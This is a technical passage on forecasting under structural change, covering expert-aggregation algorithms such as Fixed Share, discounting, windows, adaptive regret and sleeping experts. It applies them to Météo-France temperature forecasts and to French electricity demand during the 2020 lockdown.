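Windows and discounts assume that older data are less relevant. Econometricians have found that the ideal weights on past data depend on how the world changes. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2011), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, study a series whose average jumps once, with n observations before the jump and m after it. The jump is λ standard deviations of the noise, and the forecast is a weighted average of all the observations.

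The weights that minimize the expected squared error are constant within each regime. Each observation after the jump counts

1 + n·λ²

times as much as each observation before it. Old observations bias the forecast towards the old average, but they also help to average out noise. When the new observations are few and the jump is small, the second effect is worth having.

With 95 old observations, 5 new ones and a jump of half a standard deviation, each new observation counts about 25 times as much as an old one, yet the old ones together still receive 43% of the weight. If the jump is two standard deviations, their share falls to 5%. This table gives the expected squared error as a fraction of what equal weights on all 100 observations would give:

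| Weights | Jump of 0.5 | Jump of 1 | Jump of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.901 | 0.610 | 0.258 |
| Only the 5 new observations | 0.971 | 0.628 | 0.260 |
| Discount with γ = 0.95 | 0.973 | 0.924 | 0.872 |

After a small jump, dropping all the old data is nearly as bad as discounting it smoothly. After a large jump, dropping it is almost ideal, while the smooth discount does badly because it still gives 77% of the weight to data from the old regime.

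The result applies to experts if the series is the difference between two experts' losses. If A's advantage of 0.1 standard deviations becomes an equal advantage for B, the jump λ is 0.2 standard deviations. With 200 old rounds, the optimal weights count a new round 9 times as much as an old one, so B has the lower weighted average loss after about 22 new rounds. With a very long first regime, this rises to 1/λ² = 25 rounds. Calculating these weights requires knowing the date and size of the change but not its direction, so these figures show how long a well-informed forecaster might sensibly wait before switching to B.

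Exponential discounting is optimal under a different kind of change. If the average drifts by a small random step in every round, with a standard deviation of δ times that of the noise, Pesaran and colleagues show that the ideal discount satisfies

δ = (1−γ)/√γ.

A discount factor of 0.99 suits a drift of about 1% of the noise per round, and 0.95 suits about 5%. Discounting suits experts that improve or decline gradually, while discarding all data from before a known date suits an abrupt change, such as a weather centre replacing its model.

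With several jumps, the ideal weights are not always highest for the latest regime, because the bias from an early regime may offset the bias from an intermediate one.

In practice the date of a jump is uncertain, and estimates of it are often poor enough to make forecasts worse. Pesaran and colleagues therefore average the optimal weights over all possible dates, treating each as equally likely. If the jump is large, the averaged weight on observation t out of T is about −ln(1 − t/T)/T, which puts half the total weight on the most recent 19% of the data. This scheme has no discount factor to tune. But if it is applied to loss differences, and the gap between the experts is the same size before and after the jump, it lags by about 23% of the length of the first regime, so a long history still slows it down.

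Pesaran and colleagues tested these methods on forecasts of economic growth in nine industrial countries from 1994 to 2009. Methods that relied on estimated break dates did poorly, while the averaged weights and exponential discounting were both much more accurate than equal weights.

*Forecasting in the presence of recent structural change* (Eklund, Kapetanios and Price, 2010), a Bank of England paper, compares monitoring for breaks with discounting older data. Standard tests can't find a recent break because they need between 5% and 15% of the sample to lie after it. The monitoring method instead checks each new observation. After it signals a break, it gradually shifts weight to a model fitted only to later data. This made forecasts neither much worse nor much better.

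For breaks that recur at random, Eklund and colleagues prove that exponential weighting has a lower expected squared error than a rolling window. The rolling window does better than averaging forecasts from many windows. They found no general ranking for a single break at a fixed date. In simulations and on about 200 British and American economic series, averaging over many windows often improved on using all the data and rarely did much worse, so they suggest this averaging as a default.

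They also cite a contrary result from Clark and McCracken, who ranked fixed rolling windows and discounted least squares among the worst methods across a wide range of models, horizons and variables. One possible explanation, based on the accuracy formula, is that economic series are short, often a few hundred quarterly or monthly values. A discount fast enough to follow a change within such a sample leaves few observations for ranking models that differ only slightly.

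## Keeping some weight on every expert

Discounts and windows keep the old best expert's lead small by down-weighting or dropping old losses. A forecaster can instead keep every loss but stop any weight from becoming so small that it takes a long time to recover. In *Tracking the Best Expert*, Herbster and Warmuth (1998) proposed Fixed Share, an algorithm that does this by adding one step to EWA.

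Fixed Share first updates the weights as EWA does. Call the results v(i,t+1). Every expert then gives up a fraction α of its weight, and the algorithm divides this pool equally among all N experts:

w(i,t+1) = (1 − α)·v(i,t+1) + α/N.

Setting α = 0 gives plain EWA. (Herbster and Warmuth divide the pool among the other N − 1 experts only, which is the same algorithm with a slightly different α.)

No weight can now fall below α/N. When a regime change comes, the log-odds in favour of the old best expert, A, are therefore at most about ln(N/α). Each round of the new regime lowers them by η·Δ on average, where Δ is B's new advantage per round. The lag is therefore at most about

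ln(N/α)/(η·Δ) rounds.

This formula does not depend on the length of the old regime or on A's old margin. A larger step size now shortens the lag, because it makes the log-odds move faster without raising their ceiling. One terrible forecast also has a limited effect. The expert that once missed by 10 degrees needed 200 rounds to catch up under plain EWA and 109 with a discount of 0.99. With two experts, η = 1 and α = 0.01, it needs at most 11.

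### An example with two experts

Suppose experts A and B take turns being the better one for 1,000 rounds each, starting with A, with η = 1 and a gap of 0.2. After the first change, plain EWA needs 1,000 rounds to reach parity, while Fixed Share with α = 0.01 needs 16. The formula gives an upper limit of 26 rounds, but the switch is faster because B's weight is above the floor when the change comes. Before the change, each round multiplies B's weight by about exp(−0.2), or 0.82, and adds 0.005, so the weight settles at about 2.7% of the total.

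That 2.7% is the price of the shorter lag. It costs about 0.0054 in every round, or 5.4 per regime. The slow start after a change costs another 3.1, for a total of 8.5 per regime, compared with an average of 100 for plain EWA. This table shows how the costs depend on α:

| α | Weight on the worse expert in quiet times | Lag in rounds | Excess loss per regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21% | 6 | 43.6 |
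| 0.01 | 2.7% | 16 | 8.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.28% | 27 | 5.9 |
| 0.0001 | 0.03% | 38 | 7.8 |

The best of these values of α is 0.001, which is also the fraction of rounds in which the best expert changes. An α that is too large adds loss in every round, while one that is too small lengthens the lag by only about 11 or 12 rounds for each tenfold reduction.

At η = 5 and α = 0.01, the lag falls to 5 rounds and only 0.8% of the weight stays on the worse expert. However, the log-odds in favor of A are only about 4.8 in quiet times. A single round in which A happens to lose 1 unit more than B lowers them by 5 and puts B ahead, even though the regime has not changed.

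So Fixed Share still trades speed against accuracy. Suppose the gap is a tenth of the noise in the loss difference, as in the earlier tables for discounts, and the two experts swap places at random, once every 1,000 rounds on average. If the noise is normal, η = 2Δ/σ², and α/2 equals the chance of a swap in each round, then Fixed Share's weights are the exact probabilities, given the losses so far, that each expert is now the better one. No rule based only on those losses can pick the better expert more often than choosing the one with the larger weight. Even so, by a continuous-time approximation, this choice is wrong in about 13% of rounds, or 132 rounds per regime. The best discount in the earlier table was wrong in 155 rounds per regime, with regimes of exactly 1,000 rounds.

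A forecaster can also impose the floor directly, by raising any weight that falls below it and reducing the others to compensate. Herbster and Warmuth also introduced this method, and Lu and Zhang (2019) build on it in *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert*. In the example, a floor of 0.5% gives a lag of 27 rounds. Fixed Share achieves the same lag with α = 0.001 while leaving only 0.28% on the worse expert, because it keeps adding to B's weight as it grows. In the worst case the difference is small, and Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove nearly identical regret bounds for the two methods.

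### Tracking regret and the price of a switch

Static regret doesn't register any of this improvement, but tracking regret does:

tracking regret = the forecaster's cumulative loss − that of the best sequence of experts with at most k switches.

With k = 0 this is static regret. Other papers use the names shifting regret and switching regret.

We can derive a bound on tracking regret by running EWA on sequences of experts instead of on the experts themselves, as Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz (2010), in *Online Learning with Shifting and Drifting Experts*, do in their lecture notes. Each sequence says which expert to follow in each round. There are N^T of them, so equal starting weights would give a useless bound. Suppose instead that the prior draws the first expert at random. In each later round, it keeps the current expert with probability 1 − α and otherwise draws one of the N experts at random.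 A sequence with k switches then has a prior probability of at least

(1/N) · (α/N)^k · (1 − α)^(T−1−k).

As in the earlier bound for unequal starting weights, the logarithm of one over this probability replaces ln(N). For convex losses between 0 and 1,

tracking regret ≤ [ln(N) + k·ln(N/α) + (T−1−k)·ln(1/(1−α))]/η + η·T/8.

Nobody needs to store N^T weights. All the sequences that follow expert i in round t make the same forecast and incur the same loss, so the algorithm needs only their total weight. After the loss, a fraction 1 − α of that total stays with expert i and the rest spreads evenly over all experts, which is exactly the Fixed Share update. (The switch distribution uses the same shortcut.)

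The term ln(N/α)/η accounts for the extra loss from one switch. The lag after a switch is at most about ln(N/α)/(η·Δ) rounds, and the forecaster loses up to Δ extra in each of them, which gives ln(N/α)/η in total. The gap Δ cancels, as it did in the extra loss from the lag under plain EWA.

For 10 experts, 1,000 rounds and four switches, the best settings are α = 0.004 and η = 0.55, which give a bound of 137. A forecaster who knew when the switches came and restarted EWA at each one would have a bound of 76 if the five regimes were equally long. Not knowing the switch times therefore makes the bound less than twice as large. Under log loss, where the term η·T/8 disappears, this increase grows with the number of switches and only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

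### Experts that return

Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, compared plain EWA with Fixed Share on artificial data with 20,000 experts and 1,400 rounds. Each outcome was randomly 0 or 1. In each section of 200 rounds, one expert's forecasts were within 0.15 of the outcome and the other experts' were within 0.5, which gives expected squared errors of 0.0075 and 0.083 respectively. The best experts in the seven sections were, in order, experts 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1 and 2.

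Plain EWA learns to follow expert 1 in the first section and then, in Bousquet and Warmuth's words, "gets stuck" with it. It does as well as the best expert only in the sections where expert 1 is best. This is the one-sided lag that repeated changes can cause. On average, expert 2 catches up with expert 1 but never gets ahead, and expert 3 never catches up because it is best in only one section.

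Fixed Share lost more at the start of every section and then recovered. Bousquet and Warmuth used a step size of 2 and set α to 6/1399, the number of changes divided by one less than the number of rounds. By the formula, the lag is at most about 100 rounds, or half a section. Most of it comes from the large pool, since ln(20,000) accounts for 9.9 of the 15.4 units of log-odds that a new best expert may have to make up.

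Fixed Share can do worse than plain EWA when some regimes are short. It did so in another simulation, where expert 1 was best for 200 rounds, expert 2 for 50, and so on in turn, for 3,200 rounds. In 50 rounds, expert 2 gains only about 7.6 units of log-odds on expert 1, while the distance from the floor is 14.6. By this arithmetic, its weight is still below 1% when its regime ends. Fixed Share therefore gains almost nothing from the short regimes, yet it keeps about 7% of the weight on inferior experts during the long ones. Plain EWA stays with expert 1, so it loses in the short regimes but puts almost no weight on inferior experts in the long ones.

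Dividing the shared weight equally among all experts is the same as mixing in a little of the starting weights. Bousquet and Warmuth instead mix in a little of every past weight vector, either equally or with coefficients proportional to 1/d for the vector from d rounds ago. An expert that was best before had a large weight in some of those vectors, so its floor is higher than that of the thousands of experts that never did well.

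Suppose expert 2's past weights average 20%, the share of rounds in which it is best. Equal mixing would then raise its floor from 0.0000005 to about 0.002, and it would need about 41 rounds to reach parity, which fits within a 50-round section. In the simulation with 1/d coefficients, expert 2's weight rose a little higher in each short section, and after five such sections it could recover in time.

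The memory also lasted over long gaps. When ten experts took turns being best for 200 rounds each, over three cycles, the past-mixing method recovered faster in the second and third cycles, even though nearly 2,000 rounds had passed since each expert was last best. In the first cycle it did slightly worse than Fixed Share, because no experts were returning yet and the weight reserved for them was wasted. Equal mixing needs only twice the storage of plain EWA, because the forecaster can keep a running average of past weights. The 1/d version needs all past weight vectors, or about N·ln(t) numbers if the forecaster stores averages over blocks of rounds.

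Assos, Brahmbhatt and Hazan (2026), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization*, give the theoretical limit for a best sequence that moves among only m of the N experts. No algorithm can guarantee a regret under log loss of lower order than

m·ln(N/m) + k·ln(m) + k·ln(T/k).

The terms account for identifying the m experts, choosing among them at each switch, and locating the switches. For the simulation with 50-round sections, this expression is about 180 in units of 1/η, compared with about 480 for the Fixed Share bound and about 400 for the bound for past mixing with 1/d coefficients. The Fixed Share bound includes a ln(20,000) term for every switch, while the past mixing bound includes it only once for each of the two experts.

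Assos and colleagues also study comparisons that move among points in a continuous space, such as different settings of a model with many parameters. A version of Bousquet and Warmuth's method can still benefit when the comparison returns to old points, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If a standard conjecture about finding hidden structure in random hypergraphs holds, no fast algorithm can match this method for some common types of loss, even with only two points to remember.

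### Choosing the share rate

In their simulations, Bousquet and Warmuth set α to k/(T − 1), the value that minimizes the regret bound. Here k is the true number of switches, which a forecaster doesn't know in advance.

Variable Share, also by Herbster and Warmuth, makes the choice matter less by linking the sharing to the losses, which must lie between 0 and 1. An expert with a loss of ℓ keeps a fraction (1 − α)^ℓ of its weight and shares the rest, so an expert that forecasts perfectly shares nothing. Suppose the better expert in the two-expert example loses 0 in every round and the worse one loses 0.2. During a quiet regime, A keeps almost all the weight. Once A starts losing 0.2 per round, it shares about 0.2% of its weight per round. With α = 0.01, the lag is then about 27 rounds instead of 16, but the excess loss per regime falls from 8.5 to about 5.5.

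Herbster and Warmuth prove that the extra loss of the variable-share algorithm depends on the loss of the best sequence of experts and not on the number of rounds. Its advantage over fixed share is smaller when even the best expert makes sizable errors, because that expert then keeps giving up weight while it is still the best. In Bousquet and Warmuth's main simulation, where the best expert was very accurate, variable share did better than fixed share. They also suggest a lazy version that shares weight only when the combination's accumulated loss reaches 1, then resets the total.

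Another approach is to treat α as unknown and learn it. In Bousquet's *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-Line Shifting Algorithms*, the prior over sequences averages over all values of α from 0 to 1. The algorithm keeps a separate weight for each combination of an expert and a number of switches so far. The extra loss, compared with the best α in hindsight, is at most

[ln(2) + ½·ln(T − 1)]/η.

For 1,000 rounds and η = 1 this is about 4.1, less than the extra loss from a single switch in most settings. The drawback is that memory use grows in proportion to N·T.

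A version that needs less computation runs a few copies of Fixed Share with different values of α and combines them with EWA. *Safe Portfolio Learning from Untrusted Predictions* (2026) does this for an investor who must decide in each period whether to follow a prediction, bet against it or play safe, because nobody can know the economically right switching rate beforehand. The regret bound includes the regret for the best α on the grid, plus a term for running several copies.

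The share rate can also fall over time, which removes the need to know k or T. *A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret* (Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues, 2016) analyses a rate of 1/t in round t. For 10 experts, 1,000 rounds and four switches, under log loss with η = 1, its formulas give a total regret of about 46 for this rate and about 37 for the best constant α. With this rate, the lag grows slowly over time because the floor on each weight is about 1/(N·t). After ten years of daily forecasts with 10 experts, the lag at η = 1 and a gap of 0.2 is at most about 53 days.

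Faster decay further reduces the extra loss during quiet periods. With a rate of 1/t², the total extra loss compared with plain EWA is less than 1 unit, however long the run lasts. But the extra loss from a switch in round t then contains 2·ln(t) instead of ln(t). This rate suits experts whose ranking eventually settles, but a service whose experts keep changing places needs a rate that doesn't decay to zero.

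*Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (2026) lets both the share rate and the distribution of the shared weight change each round. A transformer, the type of model used in chatbots, can set both. Raising the rate just before a change would shorten the lag without the drawbacks of a permanently high α, provided the data contain some advance sign of the change.

### Several memories at once

A single α and a single η suit one typical regime length. When regime lengths vary, researchers combine several copies of an algorithm, each with a different start time or forgetting speed.

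They usually judge such methods by adaptive regret, the largest static regret over any unbroken stretch of rounds. It is closely related to tracking regret: a forecaster with small regret on every stretch also has small regret on each regime, so adding up the regimes gives a tracking bound. Adamskiy and colleagues calculate the exact worst case of this regret for Fixed Share under log loss with η = 1. With constant α, it is

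ln(N − 1) − ln(α) − (length of the stretch − 1)·ln(1 − α)

for any stretch that starts after round 1. (Here α is the fraction that each expert passes to the others.) The worst case is an expert that fails completely in one round and is then the only good one.

An intuitive way to get low adaptive regret is to start a fresh copy of EWA in every round. Whenever the regime changes, one copy starts at the change and has no old lead to overcome. A top-level EWA combines the copies, giving the copy that starts in round t a weight of 1/t. Hazan and Seshadhri introduced this method as Follow the Leading History. Adamskiy and colleagues prove that, under log loss, it makes exactly the same forecasts as Fixed Share with a share rate of 1/t. The two match because a new copy spreads its 1/t weight equally over the N experts, which gives each expert the same 1/(N·t) that Fixed Share would add. Adamskiy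 and colleagues also prove that no algorithm has a smaller worst-case adaptive regret on every stretch than Fixed Share with suitably chosen rates.

So under log loss, restarted copies of EWA add nothing to Fixed Share. For other bounded losses, the step size complicates matters. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that when Fixed Share is tuned for stretches of up to τ rounds, its regret on any of them is at most

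√(τ·ln(e·N·τ)/2),

where e is 2.718. For 10 experts and τ = 200, this is 29, which is informative. On a stretch of 20 rounds, the same tuning still guarantees only 29, although no forecaster can lose more than 20. A short regime needs a large step size and a long one needs a small step size, and Fixed Share has only one.

Strongly adaptive methods aim for lower regret on shorter stretches. *Adaptive Regret of Convex and Smooth Functions* (Zhang, Liu and Zhou, 2019) describes their common design as a basic algorithm, a set of intervals on which to run copies of it, and a top-level algorithm that combines the copies active in each round. Starting a copy in every round would mean running 1,000 copies by round 1,000, so a common choice is to divide time repeatedly, into blocks of 1 round, 2 rounds, 4 rounds, 8 rounds and so on, with one copy for each block. About 10 copies are then active in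 round 1,000, and blocks can be combined to cover any stretch efficiently. Each copy can use the step size that suits the length of its block.

In *Online Convex Optimisation*, Pasteris, Hicks and colleagues (2024) improved the guarantee with an algorithm called RESET. Level i restarts a copy every 2^i rounds. RESET starts with the forecast from the level with the shortest memory and mixes in the forecasts from the other levels one at a time, in order of increasing memory. Each level's mixing weight returns to one half whenever that level restarts.

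RESET is not told when the regimes change, but its total regret is still proportional to the sum of √(regime length) over all regimes, the same order as if it had been given the dates in advance. The previous best bounds were larger by a factor of √ln(T). The gain over Fixed Share is greatest when regimes have very different lengths. With one regime of a million rounds and 99 regimes of 100 rounds each, the sum of the square roots is about 2,000, while Fixed Share's bound grows with √(number of regimes × T), which is about 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

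However, the constants in RESET's bound are large. With EWA as the basic algorithm and 10 experts, the bound is about 17.4·√(regime length) per regime, which exceeds the largest possible loss for any regime shorter than about 300 rounds. For five regimes of 200 rounds, Fixed Share guarantees regret of at most 137, while RESET's bound is vacuous. RESET is also not strongly adaptive, because it bounds only the total regret over all regimes, not the regret on each stretch.

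Two papers from September 2026 combine several memory lengths in settings where changing decisions is penalized. *Dynamic Regret in Online Convex Optimization with Indicator Switching Costs* runs Fixed Share at several time scales, with smaller step sizes for longer scales, and combines the results two at a time until one remains. *Cost-Sensitive Online Window Size Selection for Portfolio Management* treats sliding windows of different lengths as the experts. It measures tracking regret against the best sequence of window lengths, so the best length may change over time.

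### Whether the top-level weights lag too

Combining copies adds a second set of weights, which can lag for the same reason as the original ones. Suppose a forecaster uses plain EWA to combine two rules that each follow the expert with the lower discounted loss, one with a discount factor of 0.99 and the other with 0.999. The gap Δ is again a tenth of the noise. While the regime is stable, the short-memory rule picks the wrong expert about 8% of the time and the long-memory rule almost never does, so the long-memory rule's lead grows by about 0.08·Δ per round.

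When the regime changes, the short-memory rule switches after about 69 rounds and the long-memory rule after as many as 693. In between, the short-memory rule gains about 0.92·Δ per round on the long-memory rule. If the quiet period lasted 1,000 rounds, the short-memory rule starts with a deficit of 80·Δ, and the top-level weights are equal about 156 rounds after the change. If the quiet period lasted 10,000 rounds, the deficit is 800·Δ. The short-memory rule can gain only about 570·Δ before the long-memory rule also switches, so it never gets the larger weight. After about 7,000 quiet rounds, a plain EWA at the top level makes the short-memory rule almost useless.

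The top level can also use Fixed Share. In *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation*, Jun and Ohn (2026) combine several Bayesian forecasting rules in this way, and they point out that the sharing step lets the weights recover after a regime change. With two rules, a top-level share rate of 0.001, a step size of 1 and a gap of 0.1, the short-memory rule would reach parity at most about 83 rounds after it switches. Adding its own lag of 69 rounds gives a total of at most about 152 rounds, however long the quiet period was.

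The danger is smaller when the copies differ only in α, as in *Safe Portfolio Learning from Untrusted Predictions*, which uses plain EWA at the top level. If the market starts changing more often after a long calm, the top-level weights may stay concentrated for a long time on a copy whose α is too small. But that copy runs Fixed Share, so it still recovers from each change. In the two-expert example, a copy with α = 0.0001 lags by 38 rounds, compared with 16 at the ideal α of 0.01.

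RESET limits the top-level lag by resetting each level's mixing weight whenever that level restarts. A level that restarts every 64 rounds therefore can't keep a lead for longer than that. The levels with the longest memory restart rarely and can keep a lead for thousands of rounds, so RESET uses smaller step sizes for their mixing weights. A lead of a given size then changes those weights less.

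## What happens in weather, electricity and economic forecasting

The most detailed evidence on slow weights in a working forecasting service comes from Météo-France. Pfitzner and colleagues combined temperature forecasts for 33 French weather stations over 1,253 days, from 30 March 2020 to 3 September 2023. The forecasts start at midnight and cover 18 lead times, from 6 to 84 hours. Each pair of station and lead time is weighted separately, which gives 594 sets of weights.

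Each combination has up to 11 experts. Three are physical weather models: AROME, a detailed model of part of Europe, and the global models ARPEGE and IFS. Three more are the same models after a random forest, which averages many decision trees, has corrected their errors at each station. The other five are the 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% quantiles of corrected forecasts from an ensemble, a set of parallel runs of ARPEGE. The temperature should fall below the 10% quantile one time in ten, so that quantile is usually too cold, while the 90% quantile is usually too warm.

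### Average accuracy and a cold spell in Chamonix

This table gives the errors over all stations and lead times, in degrees Celsius. The last column gives the error size that only 5% of forecasts exceed.

| Forecast | Root mean squared error | 95% quantile of absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| EWA, gradient form | 1.25 | 2.54 |
| EWA, ordinary form | 1.27 | 2.58 |
| Equal weights | 1.41 | 2.90 |
| Best single expert, chosen in hindsight | 1.37 | 2.8 |
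| Best fixed combination, chosen in hindsight | 1.23 | 2.5 |

The gradient form of EWA beat the best single expert by a statistically significant margin in all 594 combinations. It came close to the best fixed combination, which was still significantly better in about 80% of the 594.

The combination's mean squared error was 1.61, compared with 1.88 for the best expert. Little of this gain can come from switching, because under ordinary EWA with a constant step size, the weighted average of the experts' losses can't fall below the best expert's loss, and the decreasing step size in this study relaxes that limit only slightly. Most of the gain must come from averaging, since one expert's errors partly cancel another's.

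Equal weights benefit from the same cancellation. They were significantly better than the best single expert in 47.5% of the combinations and significantly worse in only 13.5%. Their overall error was still larger, probably in part because they did very badly at a few stations, such as those in the mountains, where some of the raw models are poor.

The weights reacted too slowly during a cold spell at Chamonix, in the French Alps, in December 2021. (The first paper's text gives the year as 2022, but the event appears at round 630 in its charts, which is 19 December 2021.) For about ten days, every 48-hour forecast was too warm except the 10% and 30% quantiles. Those two experts had performed poorly for most of the previous 20 months, and their weights stayed near zero throughout the event under EWA and the three related rules in the study, all in the gradient form.

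The cold experts were far from recovering. Suppose the 10% quantile's squared error is normally 4 units per day higher than the favourite's, but 20 units per day lower during the cold spell. After 620 ordinary days, its deficit is 2,480 units, which would take 124 days of cold to erase under ordinary EWA. The gradient form of EWA changes these figures but not the outcome.

### Shorter windows

Pfitzner and colleagues then limited the rules to recent data, using sliding windows of 60 days or more. The weights became much more variable, and even the deliberately cold and warm experts sometimes received large weights. But the average error generally fell as the window grew.

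The improvement was uneven, with the error dropping sharply once the window reached about 360 days and rising slightly at around 300 and 600 days. According to the paper, this is because the most useful past data come from the same season. When the service forecasts this winter, a 360-day window includes last winter, while a 300-day window mostly adds data from other seasons. Beyond about 600 days, extra data helped less.

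Even with a 500-day window, the aggregation missed the cold spell. Under the assumed losses, the window formula gives a lag of 500 × 4/24, or about 83 days. A 60-day window has a lag of 10 days, so the cold expert would catch up just as the cold spell ended. Météo-France's operational system has used a 60-day window for several years with Bernstein Online Aggregation (BOA), one of the three related rules.

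Some of the extra movement in the weights was harmless. The two best experts, the corrected versions of IFS and AROME, often make similar forecasts, so moving weight between them changes the combined forecast very little. Other movements seem to reflect real changes in the experts' quality, because all the rules moved weight to the same expert at the same time. For example, all of them increased the weight of the raw AROME model just before round 1,200.

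The study also included a method designed to have a short memory, the one used in the US National Weather Service's National Blend of Models. It subtracts each expert's recent average error from that expert's forecast, then weights the experts by the inverse of their discounted losses. The discount factor is 0.975 from September to May and 0.95 in summer, so the half-life of a past loss is about 27 days, or about 13.5 days in summer.

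The National Blend, the faster method, had a root mean squared error of 1.31°C, and the gradient form of EWA was significantly better in 87% of the combinations. The two did not differ significantly on the 95% quantile of the error, so the National Blend was no better at avoiding large errors.

One reason is that inverse weighting cannot concentrate much weight on one expert. If an expert's discounted loss is half another's, it receives only twice the weight. The correction step also removes the 10% quantile's consistent cold bias, which made that expert useful at Chamonix.

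### Experts that sleep

In their second paper, Pfitzner and colleagues keep the long memory and vary which experts take part each day. They use the sleeping-experts framework, which Freund, Schapire and others introduced in 1997. Only the "awake" experts contribute to the day's forecast, and the forecaster rescales their weights to add up to one.

The update treats a sleeping expert as if it had made the same forecast as the combination. The expert therefore has the same loss, and its deficit against the combination does not change while it sleeps. The 10% quantile no longer builds up a deficit over hundreds of ordinary days when a cold forecast is not useful. If it wakes only on days when it forecasts well, it can have a large weight as soon as it wakes.

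The difficulty is knowing when to wake it. Pfitzner and colleagues train gradient-boosted trees, a sequence of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones, to predict the error that the combination would make without its four deliberately cold or warm experts. The rule then works as follows:

- If the predicted error is at least 0.5°C too warm, the 10% and 30% quantiles wake.
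- If it is at least 0.5°C too cold, the 70% and 90% quantiles wake.
- Otherwise all four stay asleep.

The other seven experts are always active. The trees are retrained before every forecast, separately for each station and lead time, and the four extra experts are inactive for the first 100 days because there is too little training data. The combination rule is BOA, the most accurate in the first paper.

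The trees use information that the cumulative losses lack. Each new forecast reaches the service a few hours into the period it covers, so the trees can use the temperature observed at the first lead time and each expert's error in predicting it. They also use the spread of the experts' forecasts, since wide disagreement often means a larger error. The theoretical limits on how fast a forecaster can detect a change apply to rules that use past losses alone, so a rule with other signals can react on the first day of an event.

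| Cases | Measure (°C) | BOA | BOA with sleeping experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stations and lead times | Root mean squared error | 1.24 | 1.21 |
| All stations and lead times | 95% quantile of absolute error | 2.53 | 2.46 |
| Chamonix, 48 hours ahead | Root mean squared error | 1.68 | 1.54 |
| Chamonix, 48 hours ahead | 95% quantile of absolute error | 3.53 | 3.06 |
| November–December, observed temperature within 1°C of freezing | Root mean squared error | 1.45 | 1.29 |
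| November–December, observed temperature within 1°C of freezing | 95% quantile of absolute error | 2.53 | 2.15 |

During the cold spell at Chamonix, the trees activated the two cold experts on the right days, and including them almost always reduced the combination's error. The gain near freezing is useful because it is hard to forecast whether rain or snow will fall at those temperatures.

The gains are modest on average and uneven. The improvement was significant in 36% of the combinations for root mean squared error and in only 6% for the 95% quantile. At four southern stations (Montpellier, Orange, Perpignan and Tarbes), the method tended to make large errors slightly worse. The trees are also far from accurate at choosing among the three cases, with a skill of 0.23 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

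Pfitzner and colleagues calculated two idealized versions of the method to see what limits it. If the trees always chose the right case, the error would fall to 1.08°C. If the extra experts forecast perfectly whenever they were active, it would fall to 0.89°C. The researchers conclude that better specialized experts offer the larger gain. But no real expert could forecast perfectly on all those days, so the comparison is biased toward that conclusion.

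The trees may also lag. They train on the whole history of a station and lead time, and daily retraining adds new examples without removing old ones. If a weather centre replaces its model, the old relationship between the warning signs and the error therefore stays in the training data for a long time.

Pfitzner and colleagues also tried Fixed Share, which keeps a minimum weight on every expert. It put more weight on the cold and warm experts, but it added noise compared with all the rules in the first paper. They argue that Fixed Share suits changes that last, while a poor temperature expert usually becomes good for only a few days.

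The lag formula for Fixed Share leads to the same conclusion. With 11 experts and a share rate of 0.01, a new favourite may have to make up about 7 units of log-odds. Doing this in two days with an advantage of 20 units of loss per day requires a step size of 0.175. At that step size, if the cold expert happens to lose 10 units less than the favourite on one ordinary day, its relative weight is multiplied by almost six.

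### Electricity demand before and after the lockdown

Pfitzner and colleagues report that in 2013 Devaine, Gaillard and others used Fixed Share and sleeping experts to forecast electricity consumption. Their experts specialized in periods such as winter, summer or holidays, so the calendar determined when each one should be active.

The lockdown that began in France on 17 March 2020 sharply reduced electricity demand within days, and models could not anticipate it from the calendar. In a study published in 2021, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude corrected existing load models during the lockdown with Kalman filters, which adjust a model's coefficients after each new observation. The filter's assumed variances determine how fast the coefficients can move. If the variances are tuned for quiet years, the coefficients move too slowly in a crisis, but tuning them for a crisis makes the coefficients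 follow noise in quiet years.

Abélès, de Vilmarest and Wintenberger (2024), in *Adaptive Time Series Forecasting with Markovian Variance Switching*, built a slow filter and a fast filter for French national demand. They tuned the slow filter on 2012–2019 and the fast one on 2020, then tested on the first ten half-hours of each day in 2021 and 2022. They also ran a third filter that always used the average of the slow and fast variances.

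They compared two ways of switching. The first runs both filters separately and combines their forecasts with a form of Fixed Share. The second runs a single filter and uses the weights to set its variances in each round, so that both candidates start from the same up-to-date coefficients. This table averages the errors over the ten half-hours, in megawatts:

| Method | Average root mean squared error |
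|---|---|
| Slow filter | 883 |
| Fast filter | 872 |
| Filter with average variances | 844 |
| Fixed Share on the two filters' forecasts | 849 |
| Weights used inside a single filter | 834 |

On average, combining the two filters' forecasts was better than using either alone, but no better than using a single filter with a fixed, intermediate speed. In the first half-hour, the fast filter's error was 806, the slow filter's was 1,006 and the Fixed Share combination's was 849. In the fifth, the combination was slightly worse than both. Using the weights inside a single filter was best on average, but the ordinary combination beat it in four of the ten half-hours, by at most 5 megawatts.

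Wang, Goude and Yao (2026), in *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation*, tested daily forecasts through the lockdown. They trained seven models on French demand from 2012 to 2018 and kept them fixed. The test covers 746 days from January 2019 to mid-January 2021, including 56 in the first lockdown. The models used observed temperatures, which removes weather forecasting errors from the comparison.

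The method adds 16 correction experts to the seven models. Each one fits a regression of demand on the seven forecasts and a constant, with its own discount factor γ for old data. The nominal memory, 1/(1−γ), ranges from 20 to 5,000 days, except for one expert that does not discount old data. The MLpol rule, which Météo-France also tested, combines all 23. It gives each expert a weight proportional to its accumulated advantage over the combination, measured with the gradient loss, or zero if that advantage is negative.

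| Method | Before lockdown | Lockdown | After lockdown | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combination of the seven models | 691 | 2,453 | 907 | 1,004 |
| Combination of the 16 correction experts | 654 | 1,074 | 584 | 673 |
| Combination of all 23 | 623 | 1,086 | 579 | 656 |
| Best single memory in hindsight | 658 | 1,168 | 585 | 688 |
| Best memory for each period in hindsight | 656 | 999 | 574 | 663 |

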